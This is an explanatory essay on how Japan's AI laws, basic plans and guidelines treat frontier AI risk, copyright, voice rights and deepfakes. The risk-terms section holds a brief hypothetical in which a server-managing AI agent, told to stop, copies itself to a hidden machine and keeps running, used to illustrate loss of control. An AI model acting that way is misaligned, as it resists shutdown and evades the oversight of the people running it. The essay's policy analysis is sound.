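# Frontier and Catastrophic AI Risk in Japan's National AI Strategy

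## What counts as frontier and catastrophic AI risk, and who writes Japan's AI strategy

Japan's national AI strategy consists of laws, cabinet decisions and ministry guidelines on how the state promotes artificial intelligence and deals with the harm it may do. The oldest still in use is the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI of 2019. The most important today are the AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, and the AI Basic Plan, which the act requires. The cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025 and the second on 14 July 2026.

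Growth is the main aim of both the act and the plan, but the most capable AI models have also brought severe risk into the strategy. On 9 November 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told an international meeting that misuse of these models and "loss of control" (制御の喪失) had become national security challenges, according to ASCII's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及 悪用だけでなく、人が止められなくなる危険性も* (2026). Later that month a government panel outlined a revision of the act that would add penalties, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The strategy takes some severe risks more seriously than others.

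### The risk terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a frontier model stops being one when newer models surpass it. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) repeatedly uses the phrase "highly capable frontier AI" but does not define it, so an official could not use the plan to decide whether a particular model counts.

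The outline of November 2026 comes closer to a test. According to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA* (2026), it would cover high-performance services with enough users in Japan to pose a risk, and the computing power used in training is one possible measure of performance. The outline contains no figure for the number of users, and it would exclude services with no intended users in Japan and no link to the country. Because the user test measures reach, not capability, the revised law would probably not apply, on this description, to an unreleased model held by a laboratory abroad, even if it were the most capable in the world.

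Catastrophic risk and existential risk describe how large a harm could be. A catastrophic risk is a chance of very large-scale harm, for example through AI-aided cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. An existential risk is a chance that AI causes human extinction, or that humanity permanently loses the ability to shape its future. Misuse and loss of control describe how harm comes about. In misuse, a person deliberately does harm with an AI system. In loss of control, the system evades human oversight or shutdown, and people find it very hard to regain control.

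Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself) to break into a hospital's network and lock the patient records. Even if the agent finds the weak point, writes the attack and fixes its own mistakes without further help, this is misuse, because the criminal wanted the result and can stop the agent. Now suppose a company uses an agent to manage its servers, and when an engineer orders it to stop, it copies itself to a machine she doesn't know about and keeps running. This is loss of control, even though nobody intended harm and perhaps little harm follows. ASCII makes the same distinction.

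Neither case threatens extinction. The hospital can rebuild its records, and engineers can track down the copy. Either case could become a catastrophe if the target were a national power grid. Loss of control is closer to existential risk than an ordinary cyberattack is, because existential risk includes permanent loss of control. But a person who used AI to design a sufficiently dangerous pathogen could put humanity at risk without any loss of control. So a government can plan against loss of control without holding an opinion about extinction. Takaichi did not mention extinction in the statement that ASCII reproduces.

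In the July 2026 plan, ministers worry about "autonomous cyberattacks" and about large-scale failures that follow from chains of malfunctions. Both are easy to mistake for loss of control. An autonomous cyberattack is misuse if a person launches it, however little that person does afterwards. The large-scale failures are accidents if operators can still switch the systems off.

The government AI strategy team's *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (May 2024) has separate headings for developers of high-impact, high-risk AI, AI that people are likely to misuse, false information, and intellectual property, but none for loss of control. By November 2026, the government was considering both misuse and loss of control when it drafted its outline, according to VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*.

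### Safety, security and trust in official Japanese

English translations blur the differences between three Japanese terms. 安全性 (*anzensei*) is safety as a property of a product, セキュリティ (*sekyuriti*) is security against attack and intrusion, and 安全保障 (*anzen hoshō*) is national security. All three appear in a November 2025 slide deck from the Cabinet Office (内閣府), *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について*. Its draft principles for appropriate AI list safety and security separately, alongside fairness, privacy and transparency. Its summary of the AI Promotion Act includes national security as a reason why AI matters to the country.

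The stock phrase 安全・安心 is usually translated as "safe and secure", but 安心 (*anshin*) means peace of mind. Readers of the English documents may therefore mistake a reference to reassurance for one to cybersecurity.

The scope of 安全性 has also varied over time. In February 2025 the advisory bodies that prepared the law, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, used "improving safety" (安全性の向上) as a heading in the summary of their interim report. The text under that heading covered national guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process (the G7 process that Japan launched in 2023), cooperation by companies, and information-gathering and advice by the state, but not dangerous capabilities. In November 2026 Takaichi described ensuring the 安全性 of frontier AI as a goal that Japan shares with other countries, and in the same statement she placed misuse and loss of control under 安全保障 (national security). Because the severe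 risks were framed as national security, the number of times "safety" appears in a Japanese document is a poor guide to how much of it concerns them.

"Trustworthy AI" (信頼できるAI) is an even looser term. In the July 2026 plan it refers to Japan's competitive edge, models that fit Japanese culture and customs, systems that the country can choose and run without excessive dependence on one foreign supplier, and AI under proper governance. The plan therefore uses it as both a risk control and an export brand. The panel that advises on the plan may be part of the reason. 内閣府's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回）議事概要* (2025) records that in September 2025 one member, Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo, asked for the word "trustworthy" to be included in the slogan about making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. She argued that Japan had earned trust abroad by mediating between American innovation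 and European regulation. In July 2026 Takaichi tied the phrase to more concrete measures, telling ministers that to achieve trustworthy AI the government would review the law and strengthen its safety institute so that the state could evaluate high-performance AI (首相官邸's *人工知能戦略本部* (2026)).

### Who writes the strategy

The AI Strategic Headquarters, which the government set up on 1 September 2025 under the AI Promotion Act, is the top body for Japan's AI strategy. The prime minister heads it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are her deputies, and every other cabinet minister is a member. The Headquarters can give orders across ministries. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), its secretariat, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Promotion Office, does the drafting and is part of the Cabinet Office's science,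 technology and innovation secretariat.

The Expert Panel on AI Strategy, an advisory body, elected Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, as chair at its first meeting on 19 September 2025. Seven of the sixteen members came from companies, including Sony, NEC, the cloud provider Sakura Internet and the AI start-up Sakana AI. Five were academics, two were practising lawyers, and two ran public bodies: Akiko Murakami of the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), which develops methods for evaluating AI, and Yuko Harayama of an expert centre for the Global Partnership on AI. In the minutes' summary of the first meeting, members' remarks on risk covered deepfakes, bias, copyright, privacy and the effect of AI on children, but not loss of control.

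On 12 September 2025 the then minister, Minoru Kiuchi, presented a rough outline of the first plan to the headquarters. The expert panel met a week later and commented on it. This order suggests that the panel had less influence over the plan than officials did, though it could still get changes made.

The second plan took a longer route:

- On 19 December 2025 Takaichi told Kimi Onoda, by then the minister for AI strategy, to fill out the new plan by the following summer with investment targets, reforms, training and a data strategy.
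- Working groups met in February and March 2026 on six themes, as 内閣府's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026) sets out. Strengthening J-AISI was one of them, and it went to a group that also handled data strategy.
- In May the ruling party published the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), which has a section on moving from "Sovereign AI" to "AI Sovereignty". The second of those terms turns up in the July plan. That fits with party influence on the text, but the phrase could have travelled the other way.
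- The expert panel met on 26 June, the headquarters settled the draft on 10 July, and the cabinet adopted the plan four days later.

Ministries take part at each stage, and many of them sent observers to the panel. The National Cybersecurity Office was not on the observer list in September 2025 but was in June 2026, according to 内閣府's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第６回）議事概要* (2026). This change may not mean much, since the earlier minutes list the office's observer, Shinichi Omura, under the communications ministry.

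The plan divides the work among government bodies and uses a double circle (◎) to mark the lead body for a measure that several ministries share. The Cabinet Secretariat, which is the prime minister's staff organisation and separate from the Cabinet Office, leads on cyber defence. The National Police Agency leads on AI-aided crime and on terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons (CBRNE). The Cabinet Office leads on J-AISI. No ministry is responsible for severe AI risk as a whole.

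A newer body with a similar name, the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council, first met on 22 October 2026, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合 改革原則や実装計画、年末に中間整理*. The chief cabinet secretary chairs the council. It mainly works on regulatory reform for an economy that uses AI, but its agenda also includes reviewing the AI Promotion Act.

### Which documents bind whom

Japan promotes AI safety mainly through soft law, meaning guidelines and voluntary codes that carry no legal penalties. Staff at the Japan AI Safety Institute also describe the system this way.

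| Document | Issued by | Addressed to | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Promotion Act (2025) | Parliament | Government, companies, researchers, the public | Statute; companies must cooperate with state measures; no penalties |
| AI Basic Plan (2025, 2026) | Cabinet | Ministries and agencies | Directs government work; no duties for companies |
| Guideline on appropriate AI development and use (2025) | AI Strategic Headquarters | Everyone who develops or uses AI | Voluntary |
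| AI Guidelines for Business (2024) | Communications and economy ministries | Companies | Voluntary |
| Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | G7 | Developers of the most advanced AI systems | Voluntary |
| Guides to evaluation and red teaming (2024) | J-AISI | Developers and providers of AI systems | Reference material |
| Personal Information Protection Act | Parliament | Companies and public bodies that handle personal data | Binding obligations |

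Under the act, the first entry in the table, companies "must cooperate" (協力しなければならない), according to the Cabinet Office's slides, and the government may investigate them and give guidance. But providers can in practice decide whether to answer, and the November 2026 outline acknowledges that some did not, according to Infobae, citing the site Startup Fortune. So no document in the table penalizes a foreign developer of frontier models for ignoring a severe risk.

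### Five steps from a mention to a commitment

Governments put many risks in writing and act on few of them. Five steps separate a mention from a commitment:

1. The risk appears in the document by name.
2. The document, or a law behind it, contains a definition that would let an official tell whether a given event counts.
3. One identifiable ministry or agency has the lead. A ◎ is enough, but the phrase "relevant ministries and agencies" alone is not.
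4. Staff or money stand behind the work. A promise to expand staffing, with no number and no budget, remains a promise.
5. A statute obliges someone to act on that particular risk. The general duty to cooperate under the AI Promotion Act falls short, because it is not tied to any one risk.

A document can skip a step. The July 2026 plan, for example, names a lead agency for CBRNE terrorism using AI but does not define that risk. A list of the steps each risk has reached is therefore more useful than a total out of five, which would hide the gaps.

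Misuse of personal data is a simple test case that meets all five steps. The Cabinet Office's slides of November 2025 list infringement of privacy among the main AI risks. The Personal Information Protection Act contains legal categories, such as personal data and sensitive personal information, from which a company can tell what it is handling. The Personal Information Protection Commission has the lead, and it meets the fourth step even without a budget figure because it is a standing body with its own statutory task. Companies that handle personal information also have legal obligations, which meets the fifth step.

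These rules are not necessarily strict. A 2026 amendment loosened the privacy rule, though privacy stays on the fifth step. The amendment lets companies pass personal data to third parties without the person's consent if the data serve only AI development or similar work that counts as compiling statistics, and it adds penalties for breaking these conditions.

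## The case for growth first under existing law

The 2026 privacy amendment fits a view that has guided Japanese AI policy since before ChatGPT. Its supporters think using too little AI is a greater danger to Japan than using it carelessly. Their reasons are that the population is shrinking, Japanese companies and citizens have adopted AI more slowly than those elsewhere, and most of the harm people do with AI is already illegal. They want the government to promote adoption, enforce existing laws, issue guidelines for what those laws don't cover, and write new prohibitions only where companies won't act on their own.

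The slogan for this approach is to make Japan "the friendliest country in the world for developing and implementing AI", in the official English of AI Strategic Council / AI Institutional Study Group's *Overviews of Interim Report*. At a December 2024 meeting, Masaaki Taira, then digital minister, traced the idea to a project team in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, according to the minutes (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨*, 2024). Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister, adopted much the same aim at that meeting.

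### Too few workers, too little AI

Japan expects a shortage of almost 800,000 IT professionals by 2030, according to Transformer's *Japan's unusual approach to AI policy* (late 2025). Policymakers hope AI can make up for missing workers without reopening the argument over immigration. Some also see the shortage as an advantage. In June 2025, one member of the government's AI Strategy Council said that American employers were already advertising fewer white-collar jobs, especially for programmers, and that Japan, with its shortage of workers, was the country best placed to use generative AI. The evidence was thin, because the member was relaying remarks by the head of a recruitment company, according to AI戦略会議's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025).

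Figures on AI use look bad for Japan. An advisory study group took some from a 2024 white paper for its interim report, which the Cabinet Office (内閣府) published in February 2025. The Yomiuri Shimbun's editorial *Aren’t AI risks being downplayed too much?* (2025) gives more recent figures.

| Measure | Japan | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People using generative AI (2024 white paper) | 9.1% | 46.3% | 56.3% | 内閣府 |
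| People who have used AI services (October 2025) | 27% | 69% | 81% | The Yomiuri Shimbun |
| Companies using generative AI at work (2024 white paper) | 46.8% | 84.7% | 84.4% | 内閣府 |
| Companies planning to use AI proactively (2025) | 23.7% | 39.2% | 48.5% | Transformer |

Personal use in Japan roughly tripled between the first two rows, though the questions differ and the surveys may not be comparable. The gap with the United States still grew from 37 to 42 percentage points.

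Officials making the economic case tend to point to Japan's dependence on foreign suppliers. In slides for an AI safety symposium in October 2025, an economy ministry official put the country's "digital deficit" at 6.7 trillion yen for 2024. This is the amount by which Japan's payments abroad for services such as cloud computing, streaming and online advertising exceed its earnings from them. The official warned that the deficit could widen if Japan relied entirely on foreign AI.

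None of this shows that regulation is the obstacle. Japan had no AI-specific law when the white paper's figures were collected, so such a law cannot explain them. Shoji Watanabe, in slides from September 2025 that include personal views, blamed low AI use on people not seeing the benefits, fear of malfunctions, and a lack of IT staff in the organisations that would use it. He attributed Japan's weakness in developing AI to causes including underinvestment, a shortage of talent and data, the language, and Japanese caution. A supporter of light regulation can reply that firms are already timid without penalties, and that penalties would make them more so. That may be right, but it is a guess, and the usage figures can't settle it.

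Public distrust is a second difficulty. The study group cited a survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which only 13% of Japanese respondents thought current rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share among 17 countries, and 77% wanted regulation. If people avoid AI because they don't trust it, stricter rules might speed adoption. The group partly accepted this argument, since it hoped safety certification would reassure users and enlarge the market.

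### How the light touch won

The economy ministry settled on voluntary guidelines in January 2022, according to *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. After ChatGPT appeared, the new AI Strategy Council kept to that approach and asked two ministries to merge their guidelines, which became the AI Guidelines for Business of April 2024. The ruling party and government officials leaned towards binding rules for developers of large models in the first half of 2024, but had moved away from that position by December.

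In CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, Hiroki Habuka, a fellow at the think tank, attributes the change to the complexity of AI risks, the difficulty of assessing how safe advanced models are, President Trump's repeal of Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and the election of October 2024, in which the ruling party lost its majority and with it the means to pass ambitious laws. The repeal could not have influenced the study group's draft, because Trump signed it on 20 January 2025 and the group had presented the draft on 26 December 2024. An English translation of that draft, AI Strategic Council / AI Institutional Study Group's *Interim Report*, already includes the rule that legal regulation should cover only cases where voluntary effort "cannot be expected". Trump's election victory in November could have influenced the draft.

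The study group's witnesses probably mattered too. Nine of the fifteen were companies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta. Habuka, who broadly supports the outcome, criticised the group's discussions as closed. But the public had four weeks to comment, and the Cabinet Office (内閣府) counted 4,557 comments, 4,217 of them from individuals.

### What the study group argued

The group admitted that penalties have the advantage of being enforceable, but objected that they may hold back the field they regulate and that officials need time to draft restrictions on people's rights clearly enough. It thought a law without penalties could still discipline companies by putting their duties in writing. Guidelines are quicker to change, but they depend on companies choosing to follow them.

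The group also wrote that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a new rule might make them hold back research and services more than the rule required. In a fast-moving field, this could damage the country's competitiveness for years.

It combined this with technology neutrality, the principle that regulation should not force or favour the use of one kind of technology. In practice, this meant starting from the laws that already apply in each sector. Fraud, for example, is a crime whether or not it involves AI. The group pointed to real cases, all covered by existing criminal law, in which people had used AI to put celebrities' faces into sexual videos, write a computer virus and create a fictitious woman to defraud victims.

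A table in the interim report lists existing laws for thirteen of fourteen AI risks. Some of these laws are a weak match. For suicides by people who became absorbed in conversations with a chatbot, the table lists only the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention, which mainly concerns public policy. It lists no law (なし) for the fourteenth risk, which is that humans lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can, and that this throws society into disorder.

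Habuka defends relying on existing law by arguing that AI mostly amplifies old dangers and rarely creates new ones. If so, a government can address much of the danger by updating its old laws. The table supports him on thirteen rows and contradicts him on the last, which is closest to the severe risks the prime minister discussed in 2026.

The group said the state should consider whether rules are needed for AI that is likely to cause serious problems for life, property or national security. It left further study of mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks to the security ministries. But it was wary of defining dangerous models by their size. The EU places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and the group noted that strong models no longer had to be large. This is a fair criticism of the threshold, but the group offered no other test for which models need special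 attention.

### The AI Promotion Act on risk

Parliament passed the act on 28 May 2025, and the whole of it was in force by 1 September. Its provisions on risk, as translated in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025), are short:

- **Article 2** defines AI by its function, which is to substitute for human cognition, inference and judgement. It has no tiers, so the same provisions apply to a spam filter and a frontier model.
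- **Article 3(4)** is the basic principle on harm. It concerns AI that people develop or use for wrong purposes or in inappropriate ways, and mentions crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. The remedy it names is transparency.
- **Article 7** covers companies. They need only "endeavor" to make active use of AI, but they "must cooperate" with government measures. Universities and research institutes, under Article 6, need only endeavor to cooperate.
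- **Article 13** requires the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms.
- **Article 16** requires it to gather information on AI, analyse cases in which AI has infringed citizens' rights and consider countermeasures. On that basis it gives companies and others guidance and advice, or takes "other necessary measures".
- **Article 25** lets the AI Strategic Headquarters request materials from public bodies. It can ask anyone else for cooperation when it finds this particularly necessary.
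- **Article 2 of the supplementary provisions** tells the government to review the act in light of international trends and social change. It sets no date.

No article lets officials fine anyone, enter a company's premises, withdraw a model from the market or compel a company to hand over documents. A second paper, CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* (2025), treats the duties on companies as legally non-binding. A company faces penalties only if it breaks another law, such as the copyright or privacy acts.

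The act is weaker than the interim report in two places that matter for severe risk. The study group wanted the state to investigate serious problems, both those that had happened and those that were likely to. Article 16 mentions only cases in which an infringement has occurred. If a developer's own tests showed that a model could write working attacks on power stations, nobody's rights would have been infringed yet, so officials would have to rely on their general task of gathering information. The group also wanted the rules to cover foreign companies explicitly, because they provide much of the generative AI that Japanese people use. The act doesn't mention them, but according to Chambers' legal guide *AI Regulation in Japan*, debate in parliament made clear that it should apply to them too.

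### Penalties and cautious firms

Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University, who helped the economy ministry draft its business guidelines, told Transformer that Japan has "a culture where it's shameful to make mistakes", and that its companies would not try to innovate if they faced hard law from the start. A member of the AI Strategy Council said authorities often hesitate to use penalties when it isn't clear whether a company has broken the rules. Without the threat of punishment, the member argued, companies and officials can talk openly and officials can look into grey areas sooner, so the government should treat the lack of penalties as a strength.

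The argument about cautious firms concerns Japanese companies, but most of the generative AI they use comes from abroad. Fining an American laboratory for hiding a dangerous test result would not obviously deter a machine-parts maker in Osaka from using a chatbot. Defenders could answer that the laboratory might delay its services in Japan, or that parliament would find it hard to regulate foreign firms while exempting domestic ones. Those are serious points, but they concern market access and fairness and have little to do with corporate shame.

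Missing rules can also make firms cautious. By the end of May 2025, the government had revised 7,983 of the 8,162 provisions it had identified as requiring people to do tasks such as inspecting sites by eye. The second CSIS paper notes that the new wording allows AI to do this work but does not specify which systems are good enough or who is liable when one fails. It concludes that businesses will find it hard to use AI this way until the government settles those questions.

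### Shame in place of fines

The Yomiuri Shimbun attacked the policy in an October 2025 editorial, as the government prepared the first AI Basic Plan. It cited AI-generated advertisements in which fake celebrities solicit investments, and sexual images made from photographs of children. It called for firm legal regulation and argued that the government could not win people over to AI while making light of its risks. This objection should worry supporters of growth first, because they also want the public to accept AI. The newspaper is less convincing when it suggests that a 2018 change to copyright law is a major cause of these harms. Fraudsters were already breaking the law, and newspapers have a commercial interest in copyright.

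Defenders of the act reply that social pressure disciplines companies even without fines. Yoshinaga said Japanese firms often follow non-binding official directives, partly because large firms usually help write them. Bad publicity can also put pressure on developers. Transformer gives the example of a student who built an application that supposedly identified autism from photographs and had to remove it after a public backlash.

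Guidelines work best on people with a reputation to lose in Japan. The first CSIS paper concedes that they often fail to reach small firms and that malicious actors will not follow them. Even reputable companies may not comply. In December 2024 a member of the government's advisory bodies said that Japanese employers did not appear to follow the OECD's AI principles when using AI in hiring, although Japan had taken the lead in drafting them. The principles call for people harmed by an AI decision to be able to challenge it. The member wanted ministries to check whether companies were obeying existing law and to enforce it.

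Foreign developers are a harder case. They want Japanese customers, which gives the government some leverage, but some providers have not answered its requests. Habuka had warned in early 2025 that companies sharing information would be criticized for what they disclosed, while those that refused would escape scrutiny.

### Agile governance

Supporters rely on "agile governance", which means revising rules in short cycles as evidence comes in, and don't claim that the 2025 rules will be good enough for long. The second CSIS paper describes the act as a loop of four steps. The government plans through the AI Basic Plan, and companies, researchers and public bodies carry out their roles. Officials then check the results by gathering information and studying cases of harm, and amend the guidelines, the plan or the law.

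Japan's record of updating its AI policy is fairly good so far. The ministries published the business guidelines in April 2024 and updated them that November and again the following spring. The cabinet replaced its first AI Basic Plan after less than seven months, and the government outlined a revision of the act itself about fourteen months after it took full effect. By comparison, a council member complained in 2025 that amending the privacy law took so long that the debate would be out of date before the changes came into force.

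The loop depends on officials finding out what is going wrong. If companies can decline to answer, the government may revise its rules often but on poor information. The government also needs officials who understand the answers. According to the first CSIS paper, only the communications and economy ministries had expertise in AI, and even theirs was limited. The Cabinet Office relied on short-term staff transfers, mostly from those two ministries.

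A second limit is that learning by correction suits some harms better than others. It suits deepfakes or biased hiring software, where each case does limited damage and offers lessons for handling the next. It suits a catastrophe much less well, because the damage is done before anyone can learn from it. Under the EU's AI Act, a company can be in breach for failing to follow a required process, while in Japan, as the second CSIS paper explains, enforcement usually depends on whether harm has occurred. Either method can work for most harms, but only rules that apply beforehand are of much use against an AI-aided attack that kills thousands of people or a system that nobody can switch off. Yoshinaga herself told Transformer that AGI would require tougher regulation.

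## The case for putting present harms first

Officials can learn from deepfakes and investment scams because each case does limited damage, but many people in Japan think officials are learning too slowly. These critics want the state to deal first with AI harms that already have victims: false information, the use of creative works and voices without consent, sexual deepfakes, fraud, harm to young people and lost jobs. Newspapers, broadcasters, voice actors, the Communist Party and members of the Expert Panel on AI Strategy have each argued for part of this. They are not one movement, and a broadcaster worried about its archive may agree on little else with a parent worried about doctored photographs of a child.

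The case for putting present harms first is strong. When a harm already has victims, lawmakers can see what a rule has to stop and whether it worked. Japanese police and courts can reach many of the people responsible, while the laboratories that build frontier models are mostly abroad. Victims and their families also learn to distrust AI, which the government wants everyone to use. A state that can't get a fake advertisement taken down promptly is unlikely to cope with more severe harms. Someone can accept all of this and still believe that severe risks are real.

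In its October 2025 editorial on fraud and sexual images, The Yomiuri Shimbun also warned that people who rely too much on AI will lose their creativity and ability to think, and asked who would want to live in a society where "large numbers of people lose their jobs to AI". Job losses rank lower by the critics' own test of putting present harms first, because the newspaper was citing a prediction. The government's response is also at an early stage, with the July 2026 plan assigning the Cabinet Office to lead a survey of where AI replaces workers and where it complements them before measures follow.

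### The copyright exception for machine learning

Parliament added Article 30-4 to the Copyright Act in 2018, and it took effect in January 2019. It lets anyone, including a company, use a work without permission for data analysis or any other purpose that does not involve enjoying the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. The reasoning is that an author sells the experience of reading a novel, and a computer that extracts patterns from the text does not take that experience away. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, given the kind of work and how it is used.

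Most of the dispute is about what counts as enjoyment and what counts as unreasonable prejudice. The Agency for Cultural Affairs (文化庁), which administers the act, published a reading in *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan* (2024). It is not binding on courts. Its main points are these:

- One use can have two purposes. If a developer trains a model so that it will reproduce the creative expression in particular works, enjoyment is one of the purposes and the exception no longer applies.
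- Copyright does not protect style. A flood of pictures in an artist's manner does not by itself amount to unreasonable prejudice.
- Copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis can amount to unreasonable prejudice.
- The ordinary rules apply to what a model produces. An output infringes if it is similar to an existing work and relies on it, and the agency generally presumes reliance if the work was in the training data.

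Suppose an illustrator has 300 drawings online. A company that copies them along with billions of other images to train a general model is probably acting lawfully, but one that tunes a model on her drawings alone so that it will reproduce them probably isn't. A customer then asks the general model for a book cover in her style, and the result resembles none of her drawings. She loses the commission and has no copyright claim. Creators complain mainly about this loss of income, but the agency tests for copying of specific works.

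Defenders of the exception can say that copyright has never protected a style, and that human illustrators also learn by studying one another. They can also say that a narrower exception would restrict companies training models in Japan more than those training abroad, so the burden might fall mostly on Japanese developers. The argument about training abroad is stronger, because an illustrator who learns a style can't fill a thousand orders a day, as a model can.

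Rights holders have begun to sue as well as complain. Japan's commercial broadcasters' association called on AI developers to stop training on content without permission, and major news organisations sued Perplexity, an AI search company, according to ASCII's account of a Japan Patent Attorneys Association briefing in January 2026. The competition regulator also began to study AI search. The case for applying the exception is probably weaker for search than for training, because a search service copies an article to give a reader its contents.

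The Cabinet Office's minutes of the expert panel's November 2025 meeting include a call for the state to step in on AI and copyright. Yohei Sadoshima, who runs the creators' agency Cork, said Japanese publishers and film and game companies had done little more than raise the problem, while American AI companies were helping to make the rules through lawsuits. He thought private companies would take too long to deal with it. Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, agreed at the end of the meeting that the private sector could not handle copyright alone.

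The government chose soft law. In an intellectual property plan adopted on 12 June 2026, it promised a "principle code" for generative AI and a framework for paying creators, Jiji Press reported. A government panel broadly approved a draft code on 18 August. Under the draft, developers and service providers, including foreign companies that serve Japan, should disclose widely what data they train on and how they collect it. According to Jiji Press, a company that accepts the code announces this on its website, notifies the government, and either complies with each item or explains why it doesn't. The code has no legal force, so a company can decline to accept it. Disclosure would help the illustrator find out whether her drawings were in the data, but it would not get her paid.

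The government shows little sign of reopening Article 30-4. The August 2026 agenda of the agency's copyright policy subcommittee listed hearings on piracy and an unspecified item on the term's topics, according to 文化庁's *第26期 文化審議会 著作権分科会 政策小委員会（第1回）を開催します*. The November agenda again named only piracy, according to 文化庁's *第26期 文化審議会 著作権分科会 政策小委員会（第2回）を開催します*. Parliament did amend the Copyright Act in June 2026, giving performers and record producers a right to fees when shops play their music, according to the Communist Party newspaper Akahata.

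Changing Article 30-4 would do little about deepfakes in any case, because a person's face is not a copyrighted work.

### Voices and likenesses

Copyright does not protect a voice either, because a voice isn't a work. Performers have rights in recordings of their performances, but an AI imitation is a new recording. Voice actors have therefore relied on the right of publicity, which lets famous people control the commercial value of their name and likeness. Until 2026 no Japanese court had ruled on whether this right covered voices.

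The test case involved Kenjiro Tsuda, a voice actor known for the anime *Jujutsu Kaisen*. Between July 2024 and September 2025, a TikTok account posted 188 narrated videos on urban legends and similar topics, and viewers commented that they could hear Tsuda's voice. The account had about 210,000 followers and may have earned 700,000 yen a month, according to World Journal's *日最帥大叔聲優遭AI仿聲 法院駁回這要求* (2026). Tsuda sued TikTok's operator in November 2025 to have the videos removed. The operator replied that the poster had trained the AI on a friend's voice.

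While the case was going on, the government moved from interpreting existing law towards possibly changing it:

- **24 April 2026:** A Justice Ministry panel met for the first time and agreed that publicity rights cover voices. It also discussed whether performers could transfer these rights to their agencies. Supporters said agencies could then sue more easily, while others feared that performers would lose control of their own voices, as Jiji Press reported.
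- **12 June:** The intellectual property plan committed the government to keep discussing changes to the law on voices, including to the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, which lets businesses take action against certain dishonest commercial practices.
- **13 July:** The ministry's draft report gave the example of someone who uses AI to make a voice actor appear to read obscene text and earns money from the recording. This could be unlawful if it harms the actor's feelings or private life beyond what a person should have to tolerate. Ordinary impressions would generally be lawful, according to Jiji Press, because the impressionist is openly showing off the likeness as a skill.
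- **August:** The ministry's panel issued its guidance. AI developers and providers may share liability, depending on how serious the infringement is, according to inews24's *日 '주술회전' 성우, 틱톡 상대로 "목소리도 지적재산권" 첫 판결 받았다* (2026).
- **September:** An economy ministry subcommittee on unfair competition heard from the actors' union, voice actors and talent agencies about gaps in the law and estimates of their losses, as Branc reported in *生成AIによる「声・肖像」の無断利用、現行法の限界について議論* (2026).

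On 30 September the Tokyo District Court held that a voice, like a likeness, is "a symbol of an individual's personality" and that publicity rights protect it. It dismissed Tsuda's claim because the videos were already gone and did not decide whether they had infringed his rights, according to Jiji Press. The judgment left Tsuda without a remedy more than ten months after he sued, but it gives later claimants a test, which is whether someone used the voice mainly for its power to attract customers.

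A month later, Akahata's editorial *「声の権利」の保護* (2026) called for a change in the law to protect performers' dignity. The ruling and guidance strengthen performers' position, but each performer still has to sue, and an anonymous account can act faster than a court. Penalties or a quicker way to get imitations removed would help more.

A non-profit that monitors publicity rights counted more than 40,000 posts that copied voices without permission, with 335 million views and estimated losses of 3 to 4.5 billion yen, according to inews24. World Journal reported that videos on the account Tsuda complained about averaged 1.47 million views. With 188 videos, that account alone would have about 276 million views, more than four-fifths of the non-profit's total. Perhaps the non-profit missed that account, or one of the figures is wrong. The harm is real either way, but lawmakers shouldn't rely on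 the loss estimate yet.

### Victims with less influence

Publicity rights protect people whose names or voices can sell things. A schoolgirl whose classmates make a sexual image of her has other claims, such as for damage to her reputation or private life, but she has no union or talent agency to put her case to a ministry. In the July 2026 plan, the Children and Families Agency leads work with six other bodies on young people's safety, but the plan's only commitment is to "necessary measures as appropriate". The measure on voices is more specific, with guidelines and a named law that the government might amend.

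Some harms to young people come from ordinary use of AI. Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology fellow at Sony Group, told the November 2025 panel that young people use AI as an everyday conversation partner and may suffer psychologically if it suddenly refuses to answer. At the same meeting, Yuko Harayama asked the government to add dependence, emotional manipulation and effects on mental health to the risks in the AI Basic Plan. She warned that innovation could advance while people's overall welfare got worse. The July 2026 plan mentions excessive dependence and effects on human relationships. Her request may have had some effect, although many others had raised the same worry by then.

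Japan's communications ministry leads the domestic response to false information, but few victims are organised. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a junior foreign minister put false information first among AI's risks, ahead of privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity, and said high-performance AI was making all these risks more serious, according to the Foreign Ministry's text of the statement. The communications ministry supports tools that identify AI-generated content, such as digital watermarks, which are hidden marks that a generator puts in its output. These work when the company behind the generator cooperates, but a fraudster can choose a generator that adds no mark. Watermarks are therefore more useful for confirming where honest content came from than for catching scams.

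### Does severe risk crowd out present harm?

One argument for putting present harms first is that time and money spent on speculative dangers leave less for real victims. In the Yomiuri editorial, the priority competing with present harms was growth, and the newspaper did not mention loss of control or extinction. Work on severe risks would crowd out work on present harms only if the two competed for the same staff, money, legislation or political attention.

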